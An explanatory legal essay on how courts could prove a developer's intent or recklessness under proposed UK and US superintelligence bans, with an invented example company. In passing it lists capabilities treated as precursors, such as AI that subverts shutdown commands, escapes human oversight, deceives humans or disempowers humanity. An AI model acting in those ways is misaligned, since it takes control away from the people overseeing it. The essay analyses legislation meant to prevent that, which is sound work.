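# Proving intent to build superintelligence under a ban

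## What a superintelligence ban would have to prove about a developer

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. No developer has announced such a system, and a growing campaign wants the law to prohibit building one. Calls for a ban reached a wide public on October 22, 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Hardin (2026) quotes the one-sentence statement in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. It calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in.

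In 2026, legislators introduced a bill on superintelligence in the UK Parliament and another in the US Congress, and violations of the US bill could in some cases bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Courts seldom impose sentences that long without proof of the defendant's state of mind, which is unusually hard to establish for this offense.

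### Why the developer's mind comes into it

Superintelligence does not exist when a developer commits the offense of working toward it, and the law is meant to ensure that it never does. Unlike someone charged with possessing heroin, who has or had the drug, the developer has chips, staff and a series of models that all fall short of superintelligence.

A legislature could wait until someone builds a superintelligence and then punish the builder. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level in every area, discusses the problem with waiting. It objects to proposals that define the banned system by its capacity to cause human extinction, because nobody could apply such a rule until the damage was done, and by then nobody would be left to apply it.

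So drafters try to ban conduct that comes before superintelligence exists. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, companion to a 2025 book of nearly the same name, would forbid states to "seek to develop" superintelligence. It would also forbid activities that materially advance toward it, and the stated reason is uncertainty about when further progress would produce it. A ban on seeking superintelligence depends on the developer's aim, unlike a limit on the size of a training run. The lawyer's post favors rules that don't depend on aim, with strict liability (liability without proof of any mental state) for named precursors, meaning capabilities or resources that serve as steps toward the banned system. The model is nuclear arms control, where inspectors count kilograms of plutonium. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, from the campaign group ControlAI, lists both a ban on "deliberate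 development" of superintelligence and a separate ban on precursors such as automated AI research.

Plutonium, however, has few uses, while general AI has many. A larger general model may be both a better chemist's assistant and a step toward superintelligence, and engineers would train it the same way, on the same chips, for either purpose. Such work is dual-purpose, meaning that it serves both a permitted aim and the prohibited one. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and run experiments on AI, is perhaps the hardest case. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that it could set off a feedback loop and yield substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. But a company that only wanted cheaper and better products would also automate its research.

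The scale of a developer's training also doesn't establish whether it is violating the ban because, as Scher and colleagues concede, nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. According to the *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they work, their draft agreement would restrict research that pushes general capabilities toward superintelligence but permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. A program that reads X-rays would plainly be permitted, but it's unclear whether a general model sold to scientists would be.

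Developers' public statements do not settle whether they intend to build superintelligence either. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have publicly said they are building it. It criticizes Anthropic for preferring the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which ControlAI calls a euphemism. A defense lawyer would argue that the phrase describes a different goal.

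### The example company

An invented developer, "the example company" from here on, gives the legal tests something to work on. Its facts are these:

- It trains very large general models.
- One of its teams works on automating AI research.
- It gives its mission as "general AI for science".
- Its files hold one internal memo that speaks of superintelligence.

It is unclear whether the memo came from the chief executive or from a junior engineer who was speculating, and whether anyone read it. All four facts fit both a company that wants superintelligence and one that wants a very good research assistant.

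### The parts of an offense and the four mental states

Lawyers divide an offense into elements. In the United States, they usually start from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute completed in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Code has no legal force of its own. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code's section on mental states is mainly meant to persuade legislatures to replace words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously", with four defined terms. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022), these provisions have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code.

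Under the Code, an element of an offense is conduct, a surrounding circumstance or a result. In a murder by shooting, firing the gun is the conduct and the death is the result. The prosecution must also prove a mental state (*mens rea*) for each material element, which roughly means each element that bears on the harm the law is meant to prevent. Under a superintelligence ban, the conduct would be training models or doing research, and a circumstance might be that a model already has some named capability. The result would be a superintelligent system, which does not yet exist. A drafter who wants the ban to apply before one is built therefore has to put superintelligence elsewhere in the offense, either in the developer's aim or in a risk the developer took.

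The four mental states in section 2.02 run from most to least blameworthy. This is how they apply to a result:

| Mental state | What the prosecution must show | A developer who fits |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the result was the person's conscious object | A lab trains each model in the hope that this one will outdo people at everything |
| Knowingly | The person was aware that the result was practically certain | A lab wants only a drug-discovery tool, but its own tests leave it in no real doubt that the next run will produce superintelligence |
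| Recklessly | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do | A lab reads its evaluators' warning that the next run may well go that far, and starts the run |
| Negligently | The person should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross deviation from reasonable care | A lab skips the tests that any competent lab would run, and never sees the risk |

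Knowledge would be hard to prove under a superintelligence ban. If nobody can tell what scale of training is dangerous, few developers will be practically certain that their next run will produce superintelligence, and a prosecutor will struggle to show otherwise. The Code relaxes the requirement in one case, counting awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the contrary. But that rule applies only to whether a particular fact exists. It would help prove that a lab knew its finished model could already break into computer networks, but not that it knew what next year's model would do.

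If the ban requires proof of purpose, the developer's chance of success doesn't matter. A small lab that is trying to build superintelligence meets the requirement even if it is unlikely to succeed, while a large developer that might build it unintentionally does not. This is convenient for a prosecutor but a little odd as safety policy, since the large developer may well be more dangerous.

Under a recklessness standard, the developer's legitimate aims become relevant again, because the risk must be unjustifiable and the court judges this in light of "the nature and purpose of the actor's conduct". The example company could argue that medical discoveries justified some risk. That argument would not help if the company's conscious object were superintelligence.

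Under the Code, if a statute names no mental state, the minimum is recklessness. A legislature can choose to require no mental state at all, but its purpose to do so must appear plainly. The Code's term for this is absolute liability, though most lawyers call it strict liability.

### Intention, motive and side effects

Intent is distinct from motive, which is the reason a person wants something. A company that sets out to build superintelligence in order to cure cancer intends to build superintelligence, and the cure is its motive. Motive usually affects sentencing more than guilt. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the UK, would explicitly rule out the defense that activities involved in intentional development "were intended to produce benefits of any kind".

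This makes the example company's mission statement less helpful to the company than it looks. The question is what the company intends to build. "For science" only explains why it would build it, and "general AI" does not make clear what it is.

The law can also treat a person as intending a result that they foresaw but did not want. English lawyers call this oblique intention, as against direct intention, where the result is the person's aim. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), in which a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to hurt the boy seriously. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if the father had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him of murder. The Lords quashed the conviction and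 substituted manslaughter because the judge's direction "blurred the line between intention and recklessness". Under *Woollin*, a jury may find that a person intended an unwanted result only if the result was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the person appreciated that it was.

Direct intention does not require certainty that the result will follow. According to Oxford University Press' *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, written for law students, someone who acts in order to kill intends to kill even if the plan seems unlikely to work.

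Lord Steyn, who gave the main opinion in Woollin, admitted that the test is narrow. It may let a terrorist escape a murder conviction when the bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team, because that death was not virtually certain. He thought this tolerable because the lesser offence of manslaughter can itself bring a life sentence. A superintelligence ban that punished only intention would have no lesser offence to fall back on. If the example company's leaders do not want superintelligence but read in the memo that the automation work will probably lead to it, they do not intend it under the Woollin test, because a probable result is not a virtually certain one. They may well be reckless, though.

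"Intent" can mean different things in British and American drafts of a ban. Under the Model Penal Code, "intentionally" means purposely, and foresight of a practically certain result counts as knowledge. In English murder law, the same foresight can amount to intention under the Woollin test. But Lord Steyn warned that "intent" need not mean precisely the same thing throughout the criminal law, so a court could not assume that the test applies to a new statute on superintelligence.

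### Evidence of an aim

Direct evidence of intent is a statement of the aim, such as an email or testimony from someone who was at the meeting. Circumstantial evidence is conduct from which a court infers the aim, as courts routinely do. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on culpability for the acts of AI systems, summarizes the practice for organizations, where systematic policies can establish a company's intent even without a "smoking gun" directive. According to the paper, designing an AI system specifically to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe, but a broad goal that foreseeably leads to harm, such as maximizing user engagement, points to recklessness or negligence rather than intent. A goal like "general AI for science" looks much more like the second case.

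In 1960 the House of Lords held that, under English law, a man accused of murder was deemed to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed that rule in 1967, and juries in murder cases must now decide from all the evidence what the defendant actually had in mind.

Conduct proves an aim only to the extent that people with other aims would have behaved differently, so dual-purpose work proves little. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90 percent of developers who want superintelligence would have a team automating AI research, and so would 80 percent of those who do not. An observer who thought the example company was 50 percent likely to want superintelligence should raise that to only about 53 percent on learning of its team. The memo is much stronger evidence. If half of the developers who want superintelligence would have such a memo in their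 files, but only a tenth of the others would, the observer's estimate rises to about 85 percent (treating the two facts as independent, which they probably are not). Courts do not calculate like this, but the arithmetic shows why a case would depend so heavily on one document.

### How much proof, and for what

Whether 85 percent is enough depends on the proceeding. An ordinary civil claim must be more likely true than not, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence" in America and "the balance of probabilities" in England. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally refuse to put a number on that standard, but a jury with a 15 percent doubt about the central fact should probably acquit. American law also has an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, which the US Supreme Court required in *Addington v Texas* (1979) before a state could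 commit someone to a mental institution. The choice of standard determines which side bears the risk of a mistake. On the invented figures, the example company would lose a civil case and have a fair chance of winning a criminal one.

A regulator who wants to stop the work may need to prove less than any of this. Under section 22 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, for example, an inspector can serve a prohibition notice if, in their opinion, an activity poses a risk of serious personal injury (vLex, *HM Inspector Of Health And Safety (Appellant) v Chevron North Sea Limited*). Continuing the activity in breach of the notice is a crime. In April 2013 an inspector served a notice on Chevron over corroded stairways leading to the helideck of a North Sea installation. Chevron then had the metal tested, and it passed, with no risk of injury (Burges Salmon, 2018). The UK Supreme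 Court held in 2018 that Chevron could use those later tests to challenge the notice, though the inspector may still have been fully justified in serving it (CMS Law-Now, *Supreme Court upholds decision to allow subsequent evidence to challenge prohibition notice*, 2018).

The lower threshold for an inspector's order is defensible for two reasons. The inspector has to be right only about a danger, not about anyone's state of mind. An appeal can also undo a mistaken order, but it cannot give back years in prison. Even so, leaving AI chips idle for months would cost much more than closing a staircase for that long.

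ControlAI's draft follows the same pattern. An individual who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could face up to life imprisonment. To suspend an activity, the minister need only reasonably believe that a developer has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing the activity creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. In an emergency, the minister could order a halt of up to six months, renewable, even if the developer had broken no rule. Anyone who ignored such an order without reasonable excuse would face up to two years in prison. The prosecutor at that trial would not need the example company's memo, because the case would depend on whether the company stopped.

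## The UK bill: intention and recklessness

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's draft bill in Parliament on September 8, 2026, under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government had already declined, saying a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Ten Minute Rule bills very rarely become law without government support.

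The Commons had listed the bill's second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, for November 13. MPs probably did not debate Sobel's bill that day, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to lead on November 19 as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. On November 30 Burnham instead proposed an international compact with four "guardrails", covering human control, transparency, independent checks and misuse (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). None of the four depends on proving what a developer is aiming at.

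The bill depends on that, at least in part. ControlAI wrote the draft in May 2026 with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, and the wording may have changed before September. The September bill's definition of superintelligence, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, differs from the May draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". Clause numbers refer to the May draft.

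### The definition of superintelligence

Clause 3 defines superintelligence by the damage it could do. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. General ability doesn't matter in itself. A program that outdid every living mathematician but could not get into a police database would not qualify, though a much narrower one might if it could shut down the army's communications.

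ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier proposal by Sobel and ControlAI. That proposal's definition covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Clause 3 drops "autonomously". Read literally, the clause could cover a hacking program that is dangerous only when a hostile state uses it.

The main attraction of a definition like this is that testers could check a finished system against clause 3. But a developer can commit the main offense long before finishing a system, so a court would have to ask whether the intended system would have had these powers. Most developers would sincerely deny wanting anything that could overpower the police, but this may not help them much, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers want it to do. A prosecutor would argue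 that a machine better than people at every cognitive task is bound to be better at hacking and deception too, so anyone who intends to build such a machine also intends it to have those abilities. If the virtual-certainty test from *Woollin* applies to the new offense, a jury could accept that argument.

The example company's memo is therefore weaker evidence than it looked. An engineer who writes "superintelligence" in a memo probably means very high general ability. The prosecution would need an expert witness to connect that meaning to clause 3.

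### The precursors

ControlAI's drafters provided a way around this difficulty. Clauses 5 and 6 require the minister to name certain precursors in regulations. Four of them are "precursor skills", capabilities whose growth suggests that superintelligence is getting closer. Automated AI research is a "precursor accelerant", meaning a technical objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible if someone achieved it. All five have ordinary uses:

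| Precursor | What it covers in the draft | Ordinary work with the same aim (invented examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity attack | Gaining unauthorized access to computer systems | A security firm trains a model to break into networks so that clients can fix the holes |
| Human manipulation | Getting people to do things that foreseeably cause serious harm | A bank trains a model to play the fraudster in staff exercises |
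| Financial resource acquisition | Obtaining or directing enough money to buy infrastructure, services or staff | A fund improves a program that trades without supervision |
| High-risk technology development | Designing or obtaining weapons, or vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm | A manufacturer builds an AI engineer that designs delivery drones |
| Automated AI research | AI systems doing a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy" | A lab has AI agents choose and run experiments to make its next model cheaper |

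A skill counts only if the system can use it "independently", with no meaningful human control over the steps that matter. For automated research, material autonomy means that the AI determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods, and that no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. The minister could add further skills and accelerants.

Clause 7(2) connects the precursors to the main offense. Under it, activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill count as activities designed to facilitate the development of superintelligence, as do activities that fall within the description of an accelerant. Because this is a definition, not a presumption, it doesn't help the accused to prove that they never thought about superintelligence. The prosecution still has to prove an aim, but a much easier one. A lab is unlikely to record a wish to neutralize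 the armed forces, but its project plan may well record a wish to raise a model's score on a hacking test.

Clause 14 makes it a separate offense to engage intentionally in automated AI research, with the same penalties as clause 7. Prosecutors could charge that offense without proving anything about superintelligence.

That could cover much of what companies already do. Self reported that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, told Burnham in a letter that companies are "now using AI to build their next models". Whether a company broke the law would depend on how much its staff approve in advance. A company might try to comply by having an engineer sign off on every stage, but the draft leaves it unclear whether a cursory approval would be enough. For the skills, clause 5 disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but clause 6 has no such wording.

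### What "designed to" describes

Under clause 7(1)(a), a person commits an offense if they "intentionally engage in activities designed to develop, or facilitate the development of," a superintelligent system. Grammatically, "intentionally" modifies "engage". The aim of reaching superintelligence is expressed only by "designed to", which is ambiguous.

The word "designed" may refer to someone's purpose, in which case a training run is designed to produce superintelligence if whoever planned it meant it to. Or it may refer to the activity itself, in which case a run is designed to produce superintelligence if its size, data and methods suit it to that end, whatever anyone intended. On the second reading, prosecutors would only have to prove that the accused meant to start the run, and the case would depend mainly on engineering evidence. That is close to strict liability with respect to superintelligence.

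The draft gives some support to both readings. Clause 4 applies "designed" to chips, where it seems to describe what the hardware is for, not what an engineer was thinking. But clause 7(1)(b) already covers people who risk superintelligence without aiming at it, so clause 7(1)(a) would add little if it required no aim either. English courts also presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind unless the statute clearly excludes one. With a life sentence at stake, they would probably read "designed to" as requiring purpose.

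There remains the question of whose purpose counts, because the person who designs a research program is often not the person who carries it out. An engineer might run experiments believing they are meant to improve a chatbot, when the chief scientist planned them as steps toward superintelligence. Under the literal wording, the engineer has intentionally engaged in an activity that someone else designed for the prohibited purpose, although clause 22 gives individuals a limited defense.

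Under clause 7(3), a person accused of the intentional offense cannot excuse the work by appealing to its benefits, or by saying that it followed a voluntary safety code or was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". The last exclusion matters most for dual-purpose research. A company that put nine-tenths of its effort into medicine and one-tenth into superintelligence could not use its medical work as an excuse.

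However, the adjunct rule doesn't help to prove that the one-tenth exists. A company that claims to have worked only on medicine is denying part of the offense rather than offering an excuse, and clause 7(3) doesn't prevent that. The denial fails only if the work was aimed at a precursor. If the company set out to automate AI research to get new drugs sooner, it had an aim that clause 7(2) covers, and the drugs are only its motive.

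### Recklessness without awareness

A person also commits the offense, under clause 7(1)(b), by acting with "reckless disregard" of the risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. In English criminal law, recklessness usually has the meaning that the House of Lords gave it in *R v G & R* (2003), generally known as *R v G*. According to Lexis+'s *Recklessness definition*, a person is reckless under this test if they are aware of a risk and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to them, to take it. The case involved two boys, aged 11 and 12, who lit newspapers outside a Co-op shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming that the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and caused more than £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed the boys' convictions and overruled *Caldwell*, a case from the early 1980s under which a person could be reckless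 simply by giving no thought to an obvious risk.

Clause 8 mostly restores the *Caldwell* test. There must have been a substantial risk that the activities could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. The accused must have either gone ahead despite the risk or "failed to give due consideration" to it, where a reasonable person with "the same knowledge, expertise, and resources" would have acted differently. A developer can therefore be reckless if they never thought about superintelligence, or if they thought about it and honestly but carelessly concluded that there was no danger. Under *R v G*, both would be acquitted. In the Model Penal Code's terms, clause 8 covers negligence, without the Code's requirement that the carelessness be gross.

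ControlAI could fairly reply that the case against the old test is weaker for an AI company than for an 11-year-old. The High Court of Australia later described the Lords as rejecting that test partly because it made no allowance for a defendant's youth or lack of mental capacity. Clause 8 does make allowances, since its reasonable person knows only what the accused knew. A large developer also has the means to find out what its models can do, and a rule that acquits developers who haven't checked discourages them from checking.

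But the Lords did not limit their ruling to children. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech, thought that nobody should be convicted of a serious crime for failing to see a risk, however stupid the failure. He also rejected the worry that requiring awareness of the risk would let off people who ought to be convicted. His point seems strong for AI companies, because they employ specialists who discuss these risks all the time, and a jury would often be willing to infer that someone saw the danger. English law does permit a life sentence for carelessness in gross negligence manslaughter, but only if the carelessness was gross and somebody died.

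### Proving recklessness from test results

Two provisions in clause 8 make recklessness much easier to prove. Under clause 8(2), the court must presume a substantial risk if the activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or had a material connection with one. The improvement need not be deliberate, and a model may get better at breaking into computers because its developer made it better at programming.

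Leading models have been improving at this quickly. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament the figures in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). The AI Security Institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend. Even on that trend, a model released ten months after its predecessor could handle tasks four times as long. An expert would surely call that a material improvement, so the presumption would apply to practically every leading developer, whether or not it wanted superintelligence.

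Clause 13 requires the minister to prescribe precautions for AI developers. These must include screening training data for material that could teach a precursor skill, making sure that training doesn't reward the skill, and watching for other abilities that might carry over into it. Under clause 8(3), if a developer is in breach of one of these requirements at the time of the alleged offense, and the breach has a material connection with the risk, the breach is enough to establish reckless disregard for that risk "in the absence of evidence to the contrary".

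A prosecutor could therefore build the whole case from a test report showing that the model had become better at hacking and an audit showing that the company had skipped a data-screening step. Neither document would show what anyone at the company wanted or noticed. The company could answer the audit with evidence of its own. It is less clear whether it could also rebut the presumption of a substantial risk, because clause 8(2) does not mention contrary evidence.

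A developer that took every prescribed precaution would avoid clause 8(3), but the prosecution could still try to prove recklessness in the ordinary way. The court would have to consider how foreseeable the risk was, whether the developer ignored warnings or test results, and whether it took any extra precautions. Precautions meant to manage a superintelligence once it exists are excluded, so a lab's research on controlling superintelligence would not help its defense here. Clause 7(3) rules out the appeal to benefits only for the intentional offense, so a lab accused of recklessness might argue that a reasonable developer would have taken the risk for the sake of medical cures.

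### The penalties

Besides life imprisonment for individuals, clause 17 provides for fines on companies of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £1 billion could be fined up to £100 million, plus up to about £137,000 for each day the offense continued. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of models, data, code and hardware relevant to the offense, and then their destruction unless investigators needed them. This could hurt a dual-purpose developer more than the fine, since it would lose the science model along with the superintelligence project.

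These maximums are the same for intention and recklessness. In sentencing, the judge must consider the offender's role and seniority, any steps they took to reduce the risk, and their cooperation with the authorities. The list does not include whether the offender wanted superintelligence or merely failed to think about it, though a judge would presumably consider that anyway.

Clause 9 covers deploying or operating a superintelligence. It carries the same penalties but requires intention, so prosecutors would have to charge a company that carelessly released a superintelligence with developing it.

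### The example company under the bill

The offenses cover only activities carried out in Britain. If the example company does its work there, the hardest charge to prove would be that it aims at superintelligence itself. The memo is the only evidence of that aim, its author is uncertain, and its key word may not have the same meaning as in clause 3.

A charge of automating research would be far easier to prove. Under clause 14, the prosecution would have to show that the team's objective is to enable AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with material autonomy. The team's plans, job advertisements and budget requests would probably show this. The company might reply that a scientist approves every experiment. That would be a good answer if the scientist's approval is a permanent part of the design, but not if the team is working toward a system that doesn't need it. The team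 was only weak evidence of a wish to build superintelligence, but its work is most of the clause 14 offense, and the memo hardly matters to this charge.

Proof of recklessness would depend heavily on the tests and audits. If the company's latest model was much better at hacking than the one before, the court would presume a substantial risk, and a missed precaution would supply most of the remaining proof. If the company had taken every precaution, the prosecution would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have stopped. The company would argue that its competitors were doing the same work, and would quote the AI Security Institute, whose leaders wrote to Burnham that they "remain highly uncertain" about whether AI will outrun human control. The prosecution would quote the same letter's warning that clear evidence of runaway progress may come only once it is under way, and argue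 that a reasonable developer wouldn't wait for that evidence. The court would not have to accept industry practice as the standard of reasonableness, but it would have few other standards to use.

The memo could matter more here than on the charge of intention. If it warned that the automation work might lead to superintelligence and the chief executive read it, the company ignored a warning. If nobody read it, *R v G* would probably lead to an acquittal, at least if there was no other sign that anyone saw the risk. Under clause 8, leaving the memo unread might itself be a failure to give the risk due consideration.

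### Ordinary security and research work

An obvious objection to the bill is that it would criminalize people who have no interest in superintelligence. For example, a security firm that trains a model to break into its clients' networks intends to improve a precursor skill. Under clause 7(2) that is enough for the intentional offense, and the firm's good purpose is no defense. Government work could fall under the same rule, because clause 11 applies the main offenses to the Crown and the draft has no exemption for security research. Narayan told Parliament that a series of recent incidents with AI agents had all arisen in environments designed to "probe or improve the capability limits" of leading models. The bill would allow developers to probe a model's hacking ability but not to deliberately improve it, although the same exercises can serve both purposes.

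ControlAI would probably answer that clause 13 shows developers how to stay within the law. Developers would have a list of precautions, and the rule that treats a breach as reckless disregard would not apply to those who followed it. The burden would have to be proportionate to the risk, and the minister would have to explain to Parliament why the precautions were no more restrictive than necessary. This answer is reasonable for the case of a company that makes a general model and finds that it has become better at hacking.

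These precautions would not protect the security firm, because clause 7(1)(a) makes no exception for people who take them. The firm could not take them anyway, since they require developers not to reward the skill it is trying to teach. ControlAI could say that this is the right result, because an AI that can break into networks by itself is dangerous whoever trained it. Security firms could still build tools that detect intrusions, or that need a person to direct each attack. The firm's lawyers might try clause 5, under which a skill is a precursor only if progress in it is reasonably regarded as a sign of proximity to superintelligence. That argument might well work for the fund with the trading program, since better trading by a narrow program is little evidence of progress towards superintelligence. It is less promising for hacking, which is much closer to the dangers listed in clause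 3.

Parliament could add an exemption for genuine security research. But a developer seeking superintelligence could then call its hacking work security research, and the court would have to decide the work's real purpose, a question the list of precursors lets it avoid.

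## The US bill: recklessness and strict liability

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on September 23, 2026. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and it will lapse if it hasn't passed by early January. Part of it may return in the next Congress, for which Casar proposed a "skinny bill" in an interview released on November 11. That bill would target recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493, according to the libertarian magazine Reason.

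Guilt under S. 5493 depends mainly on what a developer's system can do, whereas under the British draft it depends largely on what the developer's activities are designed to do. A prosecutor under the US bill would not have to prove that anyone wanted superintelligence, but might still have to prove what the developer knew about its system.

### What the bill prohibits

The bill bans building or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's two definitions of the term: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

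An earlier version was broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from September 3, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains. That would have outlawed AI that only matched people at many things, which is roughly what most researchers mean by AGI.

The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason, this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The list also includes the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions,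 according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of the six, and a company's internal use counts as deployment.

Separately, work on "advanced" AI would have to pause at once. Stan reports that this means systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a figure that EU law also uses. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

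The pause raises few questions about state of mind, because developers plan their computing in advance. A common rule of thumb is to estimate the number of operations by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the limit, though half as much data would bring it under. A large developer could hardly exceed the limit without noticing, but a small firm that adapted somebody else's model might not know how much computing went into the original.

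### Attempts and reckless violations

The September 3 summary does not specify a mental state. It lists penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and the pause. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter.

The word "attempts" would make the law quite narrow if read as a legal term. American courts generally hold that an attempt requires an aim, so a person cannot recklessly attempt to burn down a house, even though they can recklessly burn one down. "Circumvent" also suggests deliberate evasion.

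The introduced bill goes further. Reason reports that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A prison sentence therefore appears to require proof of at least recklessness, but not of intention. American criminal courts usually take recklessness to mean that the accused was aware of the risk, unlike the test in the British draft.

Other parts of the plan don't seem to depend on anyone's mental state. According to the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would make little sense to let a dangerous system keep running because its makers hadn't expected it.

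Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal law sets that maximum for taking part in a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program. But that law requires willful participation or knowing support, so the bill would allow a similar sentence for a less blameworthy state of mind.

To prove recklessness, the prosecution might have to show only that the developer disregarded a risk that its model had one of the six traits. Or it might also have to show that the developer disregarded a risk that the trait could lead to superintelligence. The first reading seems more likely, since Congress would have already decided that the trait could lead to superintelligence when it put the trait on the list. Under that reading, a lab that sincerely thought superintelligence was impossible could still be guilty.

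### Whether the bill bans today's models

Del Schlangen argues in a November article in Reason that S. 5493 would outlaw AI that leading labs have already built. The main evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said in a September press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors.

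The article also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

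A defense lawyer could reply that automating "the process of artificial intelligence research and development" means automating the whole process, from choosing a question to interpreting the result. On that reading, a model that writes code and runs experiments under supervision doesn't qualify. But the text can also be read the way Reason reads it, and a lab would take a serious risk by relying on the narrower reading.

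When Casar introduced the bill, he said that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs" (Roll Call). That answers a complaint about the pause, which applies only to very large models, but not one about the precursor ban, which has no such size limit in Reason's account. The sponsors could also accept Reason's reading and defend it, since they cited the abilities of today's models as a reason to act.

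Reason also complains that the penalties cover recklessness, but this matters less for existing models than it may seem. A lab that has published test results showing that its model can hack into computers knows about the trait, so a law limited to knowing violations would cover the lab too. Including recklessness extends the law most for new models and for old ones that nobody has tested properly.

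### When courts supply a missing mental state

If Congress passed a version that, like the one-page summary, named no mental state, federal courts would probably not treat the offense as a strict liability crime. The closest precedent is *Staples v. United States*, in which a gun owner said he didn't know his rifle could fire automatically.

Harold Staples owned an AR-15, a civilian rifle that normally fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. Someone had filed away a metal stop and fitted parts from a military M-16, and in government tests the rifle fired automatically. Federal law made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess an unregistered machine gun. The statute did not say what the owner had to know. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it, but the trial judge told the jury that such ignorance was no defense. In *Staples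 v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that the government had to prove Staples knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun.

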